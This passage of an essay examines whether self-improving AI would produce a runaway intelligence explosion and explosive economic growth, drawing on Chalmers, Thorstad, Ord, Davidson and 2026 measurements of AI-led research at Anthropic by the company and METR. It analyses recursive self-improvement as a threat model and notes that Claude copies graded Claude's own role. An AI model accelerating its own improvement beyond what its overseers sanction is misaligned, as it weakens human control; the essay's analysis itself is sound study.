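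A group can also know more than any one of its members. *The origins of human cumulative culture* traces this to hunter-gatherers, whose wide social networks let people specialise and share the work of remembering. Damien Sullivan, another participant in the 1998 discussion, gave the modern example of the Boeing 747, which reportedly no single person fully understands.

Experiments with children and apes give the cultural account some support. *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* describes a study in which Herrmann and colleagues gave the same tests to chimpanzees aged about ten and children aged two and a half. The two groups did about equally well on physical tasks, but the children did much better on social ones. That is what we'd expect if the human advantage begins with learning from others. But the chimpanzees were much older than the children, so the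 result doesn't show that human brains are no better at physical problems. *A cross-cultural investigation of young children's spontaneous invention of tool use behaviours* describes other studies in which children were quicker than chimpanzees to give up a learned solution for a more efficient one.

Yudkowsky replies that culture needs minds able to use it. He thinks that even if chimpanzees could transfer skills directly from brain to brain, they would not understand linear algebra in a million years. *Representational capacity shapes both the "whether" and "how" of social learning* gives this view some support. In its model, learners who know too little give one another no cues worth copying. The paper also cites earlier findings that culture accumulates only once individuals pass a threshold of problem-solving ability.

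On this evidence, intelligence and accumulated knowledge were both necessary, and there may be no answer to which did more. If achievement is roughly the product of the two, either would have been nearly useless alone. But it matters a great deal whether becoming able to accumulate knowledge was the only threshold. If our ancestors gained most of their advantage by crossing it, machines can't gain that advantage again by being somewhat smarter. Yudkowsky accepts that people crossed such thresholds, but doubts that a species as young as ours has crossed all of them. He points out that the printing press seems to have brought larger gains than writing did, even though people could already store knowledge. His doubt is reasonable, but it doesn't establish where the next threshold is or how much could be gained by crossing it.

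### Minds that can be copied

One machine far above the human level might be enough for a very large change if human progress came mostly from individual intelligence. If it came mostly from culture, numbers and communication matter more, and machines have advantages there too. A person needs about twenty years to grow up and learn a profession, and everybody has to start from the beginning, but engineers can copy a trained program in minutes. Good also noted that human committees rely on speech, which is slow, whereas machines might communicate so closely that whether there were one or several would be a matter of definition.

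Yudkowsky gives a reason to think this might add less than it seems to. Suppose that what a population achieves depends on the number of minds multiplied by the share of its learning that each passes on. His comparison then works out as follows:

| Population | Share passed on | Combined result |
|---|---|---|
| 100 million animals | 0% | 0 |
| 1,000 people | 1% | 10 |
| 100 million people | 1% | 1 million |
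| 1,000 machines | 100% | 1,000 |
| 1 million machines | 100% | 1 million |

A thousand people easily beat a hundred million animals, but a thousand machines that share everything lose badly to a hundred million people. In the last row, which is an addition to Yudkowsky's comparison, a million machines match the hundred million people, even though each machine is no smarter than a person. The outcome then depends mainly on how many copies the available computers can run.

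The formula leaves out variety. Culture improves when people try different things and others keep what works. A million identical copies may all have the same good idea and all miss the same mistake, so they would be worth less than a million different researchers unless someone found a way to make them differ.

In 1999, Garry Kasparov, then the world chess champion, played an internet game against a "World Team" that more than fifty thousand people joined. About five thousand of them voted on a typical move. Kasparov won after four months and 62 moves. Yudkowsky takes this as a sign that large groups of people combine their intelligence inefficiently. But the team played far better than its best members could have alone, and Kasparov said he had never put so much effort into a game. Copies of a machine that could share their analysis directly might lose much less of it when working together.

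### Specialists and generalists

Szabo mainly objects that modern economies run on specialised skills, and that general intelligence is the wrong thing to look for. In 1900, mental arithmetic was a mark of intelligence. Machines took over arithmetic, then accounting and typesetting, and each skill improved at its own pace. He expects that by the time anyone builds a general machine intelligence, specialised programs will already be doing nearly all intellectual work and will easily outcompete it. The change would then be gradual, with no moment when smarter minds arrived.

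He supports this with a point from computer science. A program given information about its problem in advance can often find a solution exponentially faster than one that has to handle any kind of problem. For example, a program designed for electrical circuits doesn't have to allow for its input being a poem.

This is a good argument for specialisation, but specialists can have general minds. The pin-makers Adam Smith described in 1776 did different jobs, but they could have swapped after some training. General intelligence lets the same child become a surgeon or a pilot. Likewise, the owner of a general machine could copy it and train each copy for a different trade.

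The market has also not matched Szabo's forecast so far. General-purpose language models now translate, write software and do mathematics, tasks that used to need separate programs. They often pass parts of the work to specialised programs such as calculators, so his division of labour continues, but a general system increasingly assigns the tasks.

### Hard problems and small advantages

Smarter minds might achieve little by thinking harder. The writer Ramez Naam, whom Gwern quotes, points out that computing power per dollar has grown trillions-fold since the 1950s, yet simulating molecules is still hard. Suppose the work doubles with each electron added to an exact simulation. A computer a trillion times faster could then handle only about forty more electrons. If most important problems scale this way, a mind much better than ours would get only slightly further.

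Gwern first replies that few people need exact answers. The difficulty of finding the shortest route through a set of cities can grow explosively with the number of cities, but by 2007 researchers had found a route through 1,904,711 cities that was at most 0.05% longer than the shortest possible. A better mind may also replace a hard problem with an easier one, as warehouse owners do when they put markings on the floor so that robots don't have to recognise their surroundings.

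Gwern also argues that small advantages can have large consequences. A racehorse that wins by a fraction of a second still takes the whole first prize. Magnus Carlsen's peak chess rating and the 2016 rating of the program Komodo imply that Komodo would score about 94% against him in single games. If there are no draws, Komodo would have a 99.8% chance of winning a best-of-five match. Much smaller advantages also grow over longer matches. A player who wins 55% of single games wins a best-of-five match only 59% of the time, but a best-of-1,001 match more than 99.9% of the time.

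Gwern's argument is convincing for contests, where coming second may be worth nothing. But many of the benefits people expect from a Singularity, such as cures and cheap energy, don't depend on beating a rival. A laboratory's slight lead over another doesn't make a disease easier to cure. If returns to thinking diminish steeply, the argument supports a large change in who holds power more than a large change in what anyone can do. That could still be an enormous event for the losers. Chimpanzees lost most of their forests to humans, who were better at getting what they wanted despite diminishing returns to their own thinking.

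### A proof of the Riemann hypothesis

Mathematics now offers a direct test of whether machines can help people solve problems that the best human minds couldn't. The Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed, had been open since 1859. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge of the AI company Anthropic released a proof found with Claude, the company's general-purpose model, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The proof is written in 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The next day, after several independent checks, Lean's community certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

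The proof of the Riemann Hypothesis is strong evidence against the idea that machine thinking can't go beyond the best human thinking. It is weaker evidence about what machines can do alone, since Alpöge describes guiding the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line" in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). We also can't tell from the proof whether Claude succeeded through deeper ideas or by trying many more of them, which is the difference between Vinge's better minds and his faster ones. The proof is a great achievement, but it doesn't by itself change how most people live.

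Mathematics also suits machines unusually well because a computer can check the answers. A program can try a thousand approaches, discard the 999 that fail and verify that the last one works. But a new drug or alloy has to be made and tested, and a drug that seems safe after a month may do harm after five years.

Yudkowsky made much the same distinction in 2013. He treated mathematics as limited only by the speed of thought, and particle physics and astronomy as dependent on scarce equipment. He wrote that astronomers who thought twice as fast would just be twice as frustrated about telescope time. But he also noted that most laboratories close at night so researchers can sleep, which suggests that the scarce resource there is people, not instruments.

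Suppose a project takes ten years, eight for thinking and two for experiments. If thinking became instantaneous, the project would take two years, so it would go five times faster. A mind that was better as well as faster might choose its experiments more carefully and need only a quarter of them. The project would then take six months, making it twenty times faster. That would greatly speed up science, but a field that needs no experiments would gain much more.

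An editor's note to Good's 1962 essay warned that some problems, such as those in psychical research, might resist even a very capable machine for a long time. That field has probably made no progress because there is nothing to discover, and even a perfect choice of experiments wouldn't change that.

Predicting the shapes of proteins falls between mathematics and experiment. In 2013, Yudkowsky argued that if a machine could do this by thought alone, molecular nanotechnology, meaning machines that build things molecule by molecule, would probably follow very soon. In 2020, DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicted the shapes of many proteins about as accurately as laboratories could measure them. Six years later, nobody has built the molecular factories he had in mind. But he was imagining a general intelligence that would go on to design the factories, and AlphaFold only predicts shapes. It also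 didn't do this by thought alone, because it learned from about 170,000 protein structures that laboratories had spent half a century working out.

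## Whether self-improving machines would produce a runaway

AlphaFold 2 advanced biology, but it can't design a better AlphaFold. Good imagined a machine that could improve on its own design, and he went in a single sentence from a machine that outdoes every human designer to an "intelligence explosion". Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, set out the steps between them as premises, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to say which premise is wrong.

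### Chalmers's three premises

The argument runs as follows:

1. Before long, there will be machines at least as intelligent as an average human.
2. Soon after that, there will be machines more intelligent than any human.
3. Soon after that, there will be superintelligence.

Chalmers uses "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades, so his timetable is much looser than Vinge's or Kurzweil's. Each premise also assumes that there are no "defeaters", which are circumstances that stop people or machines from using an ability they have, such as wars, shortages or a decision not to build the next machine. Lacking the ability in the first place doesn't count as a defeater, so the condition doesn't cover every way the argument might fail.

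Chalmers's main argument for the first premise is that the brain is a physical machine, so people should eventually be able to simulate it closely enough to reproduce what it does. He adds that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers who can plan ahead should manage it much faster. In 2010 he wrote that human-level AI within thirty years would surprise him, but he put the chance of it before 2100 at over one half.

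The second premise depends on how people reach human-level AI. Some methods can't easily go beyond that level. Ordinary reproduction creates human-level intelligence every day, but Chalmers notes that getting better at it would not produce geniuses. A perfect copy of a brain would likewise be only as intelligent as the original. But if engineers reach human level through machine learning, they can improve the learning algorithm or train the system for longer, which should produce a slightly better machine.

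The runaway comes from the third premise. Suppose people build a machine 10% more intelligent than themselves. It is a better designer than they are, so it builds a machine 10% more intelligent than itself, and that machine does the same. After 49 rounds, the latest machine is more than a hundred times as intelligent as the people who started. This works only if each gain in intelligence brings at least a proportionate gain in the ability to design intelligent systems, which Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis. If the gains instead shrink from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, the total gain levels off at about 21%.

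The computer scientist Drew McDermott objected that a series of shrinking gains reaches a limit. Chalmers, in *The Singularity: A Reply*, answered that his definitions already require every machine to improve on the last by at least some fixed amount. This meets the logical objection but leaves open whether anyone could build such a series of machines. Chalmers agreed that this was the central question and was a little disappointed that none of the commentators on his paper had focused on it.

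A teacher in one of Chalmers's audiences suggested a parody of Good's argument. Suppose we train a "superteacher" who is better than every existing teacher at all kinds of teaching. Training teachers is a kind of teaching, so the superteacher could train even better ones, and a "teaching explosion" would follow. Nobody expects this. Chalmers thinks this is probably because a teacher who is 10% better doesn't produce pupils who teach 10% better, and the capacity of the human brain sets a limit in any case. The cases differ because machine designers can change the brain as well as the lessons. But the parody shows that an argument of this form fails without evidence that each gain in ability produces a proportional gain in the next generation.

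Some critics deny that intelligence is a single quantity. Chalmers replies that his argument requires only that some ability, such as programming, improves the ability to build systems that have more of it, and that other abilities people care about rise along with it. This answers the objection, but the link between that ability and the others then needs its own evidence, since programs that kept getting better at programming might not get much better at diplomacy.

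Chalmers expected that if anything stopped the process, it would be a lack of will. He once asked cadets and staff at West Point whether the American government might prevent the development of such machines. They thought not, because a foreign power would then be more likely to build them first.

### Thorstad's case against sustained growth

Thorstad grants that machines may approach human intelligence, but he doubts that their intelligence would then keep growing at an accelerating rate until it was hundreds or thousands of times ours. He considers that claim extraordinary and thinks it needs much better evidence than a demonstration that such growth is possible.

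Thorstad's main reason for doubting a runaway is that ideas get harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a pond where nobody puts the fish back, so the easy ones go first and each later catch takes longer. In the 1950s, every billion dollars of drug research (adjusted for inflation) led to more than forty approved drugs in the United States, but by the 2000s it led to fewer than one. Between 1971 and 1991, rich countries raised their spending on agricultural research by more than 60%, while the growth in crop yields fell by 15%. Chip makers kept Moore's law going from 1971 to 2014 only by increasing their research effort about eighteenfold. Thorstad argues that putting machines in charge of the research wouldn't remove the difficulty, because it comes from the problem rather than the researcher.

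He also expects bottlenecks. If one-tenth of a program's running time can't be reduced, the program can run at most ten times faster, however much engineers speed up the rest. Better hardware needs mines, factories and power stations, and nobody can make all of them a thousand times more efficient overnight. Hardware also faces physical and financial limits. The transistors in the best chips are only about ten times as wide as an atom, and a new chip factory costs billions of dollars.

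These points count heavily against a runaway that never ends, but much less against a large change. A program that runs ten times faster is still a great improvement. If AI research as a whole went ten times faster, it would make a decade of progress every year, even if a bottleneck prevented any further speedup. Atoms set a limit on chips of the present kind, but not on how well people or machines use them.

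Thorstad's remaining reason is that intelligence may grow much more slowly than computing power. The number of transistors in the best chips rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, and he doubts anyone would say computers became 33 million times more intelligent. He cites a survey of chess, Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and oil reservoir modelling, which found that computing power grew exponentially in each field while performance improved only linearly. If intelligence follows the same pattern, even exponential growth in intelligence would require computing power to grow faster than exponentially.

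However, a straight line on one scale can be an exponential curve on another. Toby Ord uses chess ratings as an example in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026). The usual rating is a logarithm of a player's strength, so each additional 400 points multiplies the odds of winning by about ten. If a program gains 400 points every decade, its rating rises in a straight line while its odds against a fixed opponent grow tenfold every decade, and both are correct descriptions of its progress. This weakens Thorstad's evidence, but it doesn't help Chalmers much, because it also leaves unclear what "10% more intelligent" means. Chalmers had conceded that his argument would fail on some scales.

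### Turing and the average person

Chalmers offers one piece of evidence that returns would not diminish. He suggests that Alan Turing's design ability was not much greater than an average person's, but that this gap allowed Turing to design a computer while the average person designed nothing of importance. If so, small differences in ability between designers would lead to large differences between their designs.

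Thorstad gives two answers. First, Turing's case is local, because it comes from the start of computing, when the easy discoveries had not yet been made. Critics of the runaway can accept that returns were high then and still expect them to fall later. Second, using Turing's case as evidence confuses intelligence with design ability. Some of his contemporaries were probably more intelligent than he was and designed no computers. If we compare design ability alone, it is hard to see why the gap between Turing and an average person should count as small. His machines also had no obvious ability to design further machines, which the chain of improvement requires.

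Both answers seem right, and the example gives very little support to the proportionality thesis. A defender can still say that the thesis only has to hold for about fifty rounds of 10% gains, or fewer if the gains are larger. Chalmers adds that machines could get most of the way without becoming much cleverer. He imagines a being that does in one second what hundreds of gifted scientists did in the five years of the Manhattan Project. Such a being might think no more deeply than they did and still be far beyond us.

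A commenter on *Summary: Against the Singularity Hypothesis*, an online digest of Thorstad's paper, turned this into the best general reply. Research may speed up even as each step gets harder, if the supply of research grows faster than the difficulty. The commenter would measure how much intellectual work machines do instead of how intelligent they are. If machines could do thousands of times more of this work than people can, it would matter little in practice whether each machine was a genius.

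### The standard model

Economists have an equation for this contest between supply and difficulty. Its usual form is

d*A*/d*t* = *k* × *A*^*r*,

where *A* is the capability of the machines, d*A*/d*t* is how fast it is rising, and *k* is a constant. It is the rule that Sandberg gave for any growing quantity, with *r* in place of his φ, so growth is exponential if *r* is 1 and reaches infinity at a finite date if *r* is greater than 1. If *r* is less than 1, the speed of improvement doesn't keep up with capability, and each doubling takes longer than the last.

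In the table below, the first doubling takes a year in every row.

| *r* | Second doubling | Time to a thousandfold increase | Reaches infinity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 17 months | 75 years | never |
| 0.8 | 13.8 months | 20 years | never |
| 1 | 12 months | 10 years | never |
| 1.2 | 10.4 months | 5.8 years | after 7.7 years |
| 2 | 6 months | just under 2 years | after 2 years |

The mathematical boundary at *r* = 1 is sharp, but someone living through the change would not notice it. With an *r* of 0.8, returns diminish throughout, as Thorstad expects, and the machines still become a thousand times more capable in twenty years.

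To estimate *r*, researchers start from an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995:

d*A*/d*t* = *δ* × *L*^*λ* × *A*^(1 − *β*).

Here *L* is the amount of research labour and *δ* is a constant. The exponent *λ* is at most 1 and allows for duplicated work, since twice as many researchers rarely discover twice as much. The exponent *β* is greater than zero, and the higher it is, the faster ideas get harder to find, like the fish in Thorstad's emptying pond.

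With a fixed number of researchers, this equation never produces a runaway. Ord explains how Tom Davidson and colleagues get one out of it. They imagine AI systems that can do research as well as people, and let *A* be the efficiency of those systems, meaning how much research labour a given stock of chips can supply. If *C* is the stock of computing power, then

*L* = *C* × *A*.

More efficient systems therefore amount to more researchers. Putting this into Jones's equation gives

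d*A*/d*t* = *δ* × *C*^*λ* × *A*^(1 + *λ* − *β*).

If the stock of chips stays the same, this reduces to the standard model with *r* = 1 + *λ* − *β*, so there is a runaway if *λ* is greater than *β*. Suppose *λ* is 0.6 and *β* is 0.4. When efficiency doubles, the extra labour makes research go 1.52 times as fast, but the greater difficulty slows it by a factor of 1.32. The net effect is that research goes about 1.15 times as fast, and *r* is 1.2. With the two values swapped, *r* is 0.8.

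Thorstad's own figures for computer chips suggest a high *r*. Between 1971 and 2014, chip capacity doubled about 21 times, while research effort rose eighteenfold, or just over four doublings. Each doubling of effort thus accompanied about five doublings of capacity, which makes *β* about a fifth of *λ* in Jones's equation. If every doubling of capacity had also doubled the number of researchers, their number would have doubled about five times as often as the growing difficulty required.

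Thorstad doesn't draw this conclusion, and he has good reasons not to. Chip makers needed factories as well as labour, and no number of clever machines can replace a factory that takes years to build. The record for chips may also be a poor guide to AI software. Drug research has had far worse returns, and in a field like that *r* could easily fall below 1. The calculation shows only that "ideas get harder to find" doesn't by itself settle whether there would be a runaway. That depends on how much harder they get to find with each improvement, and how much new labour the improvement provides.

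Ord observes that, despite its name, the model describes an explosion of efficiency, or of labour, rather than of intelligence. He thinks this makes it a cautious estimate, since the machines could also work on becoming more intelligent. But unlimited work of the same kind might not help everywhere. Much recent progress has come from training systems on tasks with answers that a computer can check. Where answers are hard to check, systems might stop improving however much computing power they had.

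### Faster than exponential, but never infinite

The computer scientist Ed Felten rejects the idea of a literal singularity. He argued in Princeton CITP's *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity* that almost nothing in nature or human affairs grows faster than exponentially, so there is no theoretical basis for expecting machine intelligence to do so. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, objected in the comments that the human population had grown faster than exponentially for a very long time, with annual growth rising from 0.001% to 0.01%, then 0.1%, then 1%. Christiano agreed that this rise has to stop somewhere, but he thought most people would call it a singularity if growth rates went much higher first.

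Felten and Christiano were disagreeing about two things that the standard model joins together. In that model, any growth faster than exponential reaches infinity at a finite date. In August 2026, Ord showed that this is a peculiarity of the formula. His simplest counterexample is

d*A*/d*t* = *A* × log *A*.

The growth rate here rises with the logarithm of *A*, and so with the number of doublings so far. Each doubling is therefore shorter than the last, roughly following the pattern one year, half a year, a third of a year, a quarter of a year. This growth eventually overtakes every exponential curve. Unlike the lengths of Panov's phases, however, these doubling times don't add up to a finite total. The sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 and so on eventually passes any number, so the formula never reaches infinity at a particular date.

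Growth can be abrupt without becoming infinite. In this series, the quantity doubles a hundred times in a little more than five years, growing by a factor of about 10³⁰.

Growth of this kind could occur if the number of machine researchers rose in proportion to *A* and each became slightly more productive as their numbers grew, perhaps by picking up ideas from the others. Kurzweil suggested the same formula in 2003 for much the same reason, as he found it hard to see how a finite world could produce infinite knowledge. Ord concedes that the formula would be of minor interest if there were nothing more to it. It falls in a very narrow gap between exponential and hyperbolic growth, and a small change in the returns to research would push growth out of that gap.

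### How long each round takes

Accounting for the time that improvement takes makes the gap much wider. The standard model assumes that every gain in capability feeds back into research immediately, but in practice someone has to design, train and test a new system before it can help with the next one. Ord calls the length of this cycle the generation time, a term he borrows from the study of populations, epidemics and nuclear chain reactions.

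If every round of self-improvement takes six months, only twenty rounds fit into ten years. Each may multiply capability by any finite number, but twenty finite gains can't add up to infinity. The same is true if rounds get shorter but never shorter than some minimum. Ord proves that growth in rounds reaches infinity at a finite date only if infinitely many rounds fit into a limited time and the gains don't shrink so fast that their total is finite. If the rounds shrink fast enough, adding the same small amount each time is sufficient.

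In 1985, the AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff described a case that meets both conditions, which Chalmers calls a "speed explosion". Suppose computers double in speed after every two years of work by their designers. If the designers are themselves programs running on those computers, the first doubling takes two years, the second one year, the third six months, and so on. Infinitely many doublings would be complete after four years.

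Now suppose the first round takes 12 months, each later round takes half as long as the one before it, and capability doubles each round. The rounds last 12, 6, 3 and 1.5 months and so on, and their total approaches 24 months. The table compares this with a case where no round can take less than a month, perhaps because training a new system takes that long.

| Rounds completed | Capability | Months elapsed, no minimum | Months elapsed, one-month minimum |
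|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 12 | 12 |
| 2 | 4 | 18 | 18 |
| 3 | 8 | 21 | 21 |
| 4 | 16 | 22.5 | 22.5 |
| 5 | 32 | 23.25 | 23.5 |
| 6 | 64 | 23.6 | 24.5 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 23.98 | 28.5 |
| 20 | about 1 million | just under 24 | 38.5 |

The two worlds are identical for 22.5 months. After that, the minimum turns the runaway into ordinary exponential growth with a doubling time of one month, so growth no longer becomes infinite at 24 months. But a thousandfold increase arrives only four and a half months later than it would have, and a millionfold increase takes a little over three years from the start. A very large change therefore does not require a finite-time singularity, so Felten, who more or less proves that infinite growth is impossible, has not shown that the change would be small or slow.

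The minimum length of a round does affect speed. If no round could take less than six months, the same thousandfold increase would need five and a half years. Ord expects the real minimum to vary with the kind of improvement. Designing the next generation of chip-printing machines takes decades, while finding a better way to train a model takes months. A program can rewrite the software tools around a model in seconds, but these tools are only a small part of what makes a system good at research. Those quick gains would therefore soon run out unless the model itself improved.

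Ord thinks progress would most likely go through several phases. It starts at the pace of human research. As machines take over more of the work, each round of improvement gets shorter and growth becomes faster than any exponential. When the rounds can't get any shorter, growth settles into a new and much steeper exponential. Finally it flattens out as the machines approach some ceiling. The ceiling might be the greatest intelligence that physics allows, or the best that silicon chips, neural networks or the available training data can support, which might be much lower. We can't infer how far the process would go from how fast it runs. Chalmers thinks the ceiling is probably far above us, since it would be a surprising coincidence if evolution had only recently come close to the highest intelligence possible.

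### How much AI research machines do already

Ord warns that measuring progress for a few years cannot confirm or rule out a runaway, because whether growth would reach infinity depends on the whole curve. But researchers can measure whether machines are speeding up the research that produces them, and two organisations published such measurements in the autumn of 2026.

In September, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. Leading a task means doing most of it from a general instruction while people supervise. Claude was at least a collaborator on more than 90% of the work, but it did none of the work with full autonomy. The company wanted the public to see what goes on inside AI laboratories, according to its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. The Chinese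 news report *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (IT之家, 2026) describes the method. Anthropic collected about 15,000 research tasks from internal work records, messages and documents of July 2026 and sorted them into 542 categories at several levels of detail. Claude examined how staff carried out each kind of task, and a separate copy of Claude graded it on a scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy.

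This figure measures how much of the work machines do, not how fast the work progresses. A company could hand a quarter of its tasks to machines and progress no faster if people remained the bottleneck in the rest. The graders were also copies of Claude, the product being assessed. Anthropic has an interest in a high figure because it makes Claude look capable to customers and investors. A high figure also supports the argument of its chief executive, Dario Amodei, who has called for a coordinated slowdown in developing the most advanced AI. Such a slowdown, if companies agreed to it, would be the kind of deliberate restraint that Chalmers considered the most likely obstacle to a runaway.

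Other figures from Anthropic support the same conclusion. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company adopted in May 2026, up from a few percent before February 2025. Research also requires deciding what to try, so the company tested whether Claude could choose a better next step than a human researcher at difficult points in real projects. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that Claude scored 51% in November 2025 and 64% the following April.

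METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, measured how fast Anthropic's models were improving, using an index that combines many tests of AI capability. Its staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October, interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on test results, computing power and staff numbers. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), scores had risen since October 2025 at 1.9 times the rate of the previous year and a half, with a 95% range of 1.5 to 2.8. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. If so, progress without AI's help would have been about 1.2 times as fast as before.

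The estimate is much less firm than the range suggests. Other reasonable ways of analysing the tests give anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from other companies lowers the figure to 1.4. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) also points out that most of the tests have clear right answers, so the result may not carry over to messier work. METR took no payment from Anthropic, which makes its account more credible than the company's own. But Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so readers have to trust METR's judgement of material they can't see.

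METR found no clear bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), notes that a simple extrapolation puts full self-improvement less than a year away, though he allows that bottlenecks could still appear. The extrapolation rests on one change of pace. If research now goes twice as fast and stays at that speed, Anthropic will make two years of its former progress every year. That is a large gain, but a runaway would require the pace to keep rising. Ord suggests that companies should have to report how long each round of improvement takes, which would help distinguish a one-off gain from a continuing acceleration.

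## How far rapid invention would change the economy and daily life

If research at Anthropic now goes twice as fast, its customers get better models sooner, but a hospital or a farm changes only when somebody there uses those models to do something differently. Forecasting how people will live therefore requires predicting how they will use machines as well as what the machines will be able to do. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues, 2026) compares economic forecasts that range from a few percent of extra output over a decade to explosive growth. The high estimates assume machines that can do nearly any intellectual task and then improve themselves, while the low ones assume slow adoption and the abilities of recent models such as GPT-4.

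### How machines could restart the old loop

Falling birth rates broke Kremer's feedback loop between people and ideas, because rich countries no longer turn extra output into extra people. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, argued that AI could restore the loop if extra output went into building machines that do what people do.

The argument depends on what an economy can buy with its output. In Roodman's toy economy, output could buy more of every input, including researchers, so growth sped up. Any number of factories can use the same design at once, so a country that doubles its factories and workers doesn't need new ideas to double its output. When the number of workers is fixed, each new machine adds less than the last. Extra laptops, for example, add little once every worker has one.

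Davidson then imagines that Google announces robots that can do any job more cheaply than a person. Firms could now add to the workforce by building robots, so output would be roughly proportional to the stock of machinery, and

growth rate = share of output invested × output per unit of machinery − wear and tear.

Suppose people invest 25% of output, every $3 of machinery produces $1 of output a year, and 5% of machinery wears out annually. The economy then grows by 3.3% a year, which is quite ordinary. But diminishing returns no longer hold growth back, so every improvement in technology raises the growth rate. If $3 of machinery produces $2 a year, growth is 11.7%. To reach 30%, machinery has to become 4.2 times as productive as at the start. That takes about 72 years if technology improves by 2% a year, and about 15 if it improves by 10%. In Davidson's scenario, technology would improve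 at an accelerating rate because the robots would also do research.

Davidson put the chance of explosive growth by 2100 at more than 10%. He gave AI of this kind more than a 30% chance of arriving in time, and more than a one-in-three chance of then causing explosive growth. Other experts were far more doubtful. In a survey he cites, all of them thought it 90% likely that growth in income per head would average less than 5% a year until 2100. However, the organisers had shown them only twentieth-century growth rates and hadn't mentioned advanced AI, and the experts rated their own expertise at six out of ten on average.

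### What might hold growth below 30%

A common objection is that ideas get harder to find. Davidson's models allow for this, and growth still accelerates under realistic assumptions because the supply of robot researchers grows faster than the difficulty of finding new ideas. Whether AI research would keep speeding itself up depends on the same balance between researchers and difficulty, and the answer to both questions is uncertain for the same reasons.

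Another objection is that no economy has come near growing 30% a year. China averaged 9.5% a year between 1979 and 2018, while catching up with countries that had already invented what it needed. Davidson replies that growth of 0.3% was unprecedented in 1400, as was 3% in 1900, so anyone who relied on this argument in the past would have been wrong repeatedly. He is right that a lack of precedent can't rule out faster growth, but it is still a reason to want good evidence that faster growth will happen.

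Davidson is least sure about physical and social limits. Miners have to dig up materials, regulators have to approve products, scientists have to wait for experiments, and everybody has to get used to the results. He answers that people would have huge incentives to remove these obstacles, and that it would be enough for one country to do so. He also points out that managers already run companies that grow by 30% a year, and that bacteria can double every ten minutes.

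These comparisons are weaker than they look. A company can grow by 30% by hiring people from other firms and buying from existing suppliers, but the world economy has nowhere else to hire from. Bacteria double quickly only while they have food they didn't have to produce. Davidson thought it less than 50% likely that some bottleneck would prevent 30% growth, but admitted that he had spent very little time on the question.

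### The slowest task

The economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones gave the best-known version of the bottleneck argument in 2017. In their model, an economy needs many different tasks, and plenty of one can't easily make up for a shortage of another. When machines take over a task, its product gets cheaper and people spend a smaller share of their income on it. This happened to farming, which employed about 40% of American workers in 1900 and employs fewer than 2% now. A further leap in farm productivity would do little for overall growth because farming is now such a small part of the economy. As machines take over more tasks, growth depends increasingly on the tasks they still can't do.

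Suppose an economy has a hundred workers and ten tasks, with ten workers on each, and every product needs all ten tasks in equal amounts. Machines then take over nine of the tasks at no cost. If the ninety displaced workers stop working, output doesn't rise, because the ten people on the last task can do no more than before. If all ninety move to the last task, output rises tenfold. If only half of them can learn it, output rises 5.5 times.

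The table shows the most that output can rise when all the displaced workers do move.

| Share of tasks automated | Largest rise in output | Growth per year if it takes 10 years | Growth per year if it takes 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times | 7.2% | 1.4% |
| 90% | 10 times | 26% | 4.7% |
| 99% | 100 times | 58% | 9.6% |
| 99.9% | 1,000 times | 100% | 15% |

At 2% growth a year, output takes 116 years to rise tenfold. If automating 90% of tasks took ten years, the same rise would mean average growth of 26% a year, almost explosive by Davidson's definition. If it took fifty, growth would average 4.7%, slower than Japan's after the Second World War. The bottleneck limits how much output rises in total, but whether people experience an explosion or a long boom depends on how quickly machines take over the other tasks.

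The last few tasks to be automated also have a large effect on output. Automating the first 90% of tasks multiplies output by ten, and going from 90% to 99% multiplies it by ten again. To keep growth steady, machines have to take over a constant share of the remaining tasks every year. If they take over 5% a year, the economy grows by about 5.3%, and growth of 30% requires about 23%. Davidson uses this to explain why a century of automation hasn't made growth accelerate. Past automation was partial and slow, and full automation would not limit growth in the same way.

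He accepts that an essential task might stay with people, perhaps because patients want a human carer. But the example assumes that nobody can do without the last task or use less of it, and firms have often found ways to do so. Supermarkets once employed assistants to fetch goods from behind a counter, then let customers fetch them themselves.

### Nordhaus's tests and Acemoglu's estimate

If an explosion were close, there might already be signs of it in economic statistics. William Nordhaus, who won a Nobel prize for his work on the economics of climate change, looked for them in a paper circulated in 2015 and published in 2021. He reasoned that information technology can make the whole economy explode only if it readily replaces other things. If the price of computing halves and people buy three times as much of it, they spend 50% more on it, and the fastest-improving part of the economy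 becomes more important. If they buy only 50% more, they spend 25% less on it, and computing's share of the economy shrinks, as food's has. On the production side, he looked for accelerating productivity and for a rising share of income going to the owners of machines and other capital.

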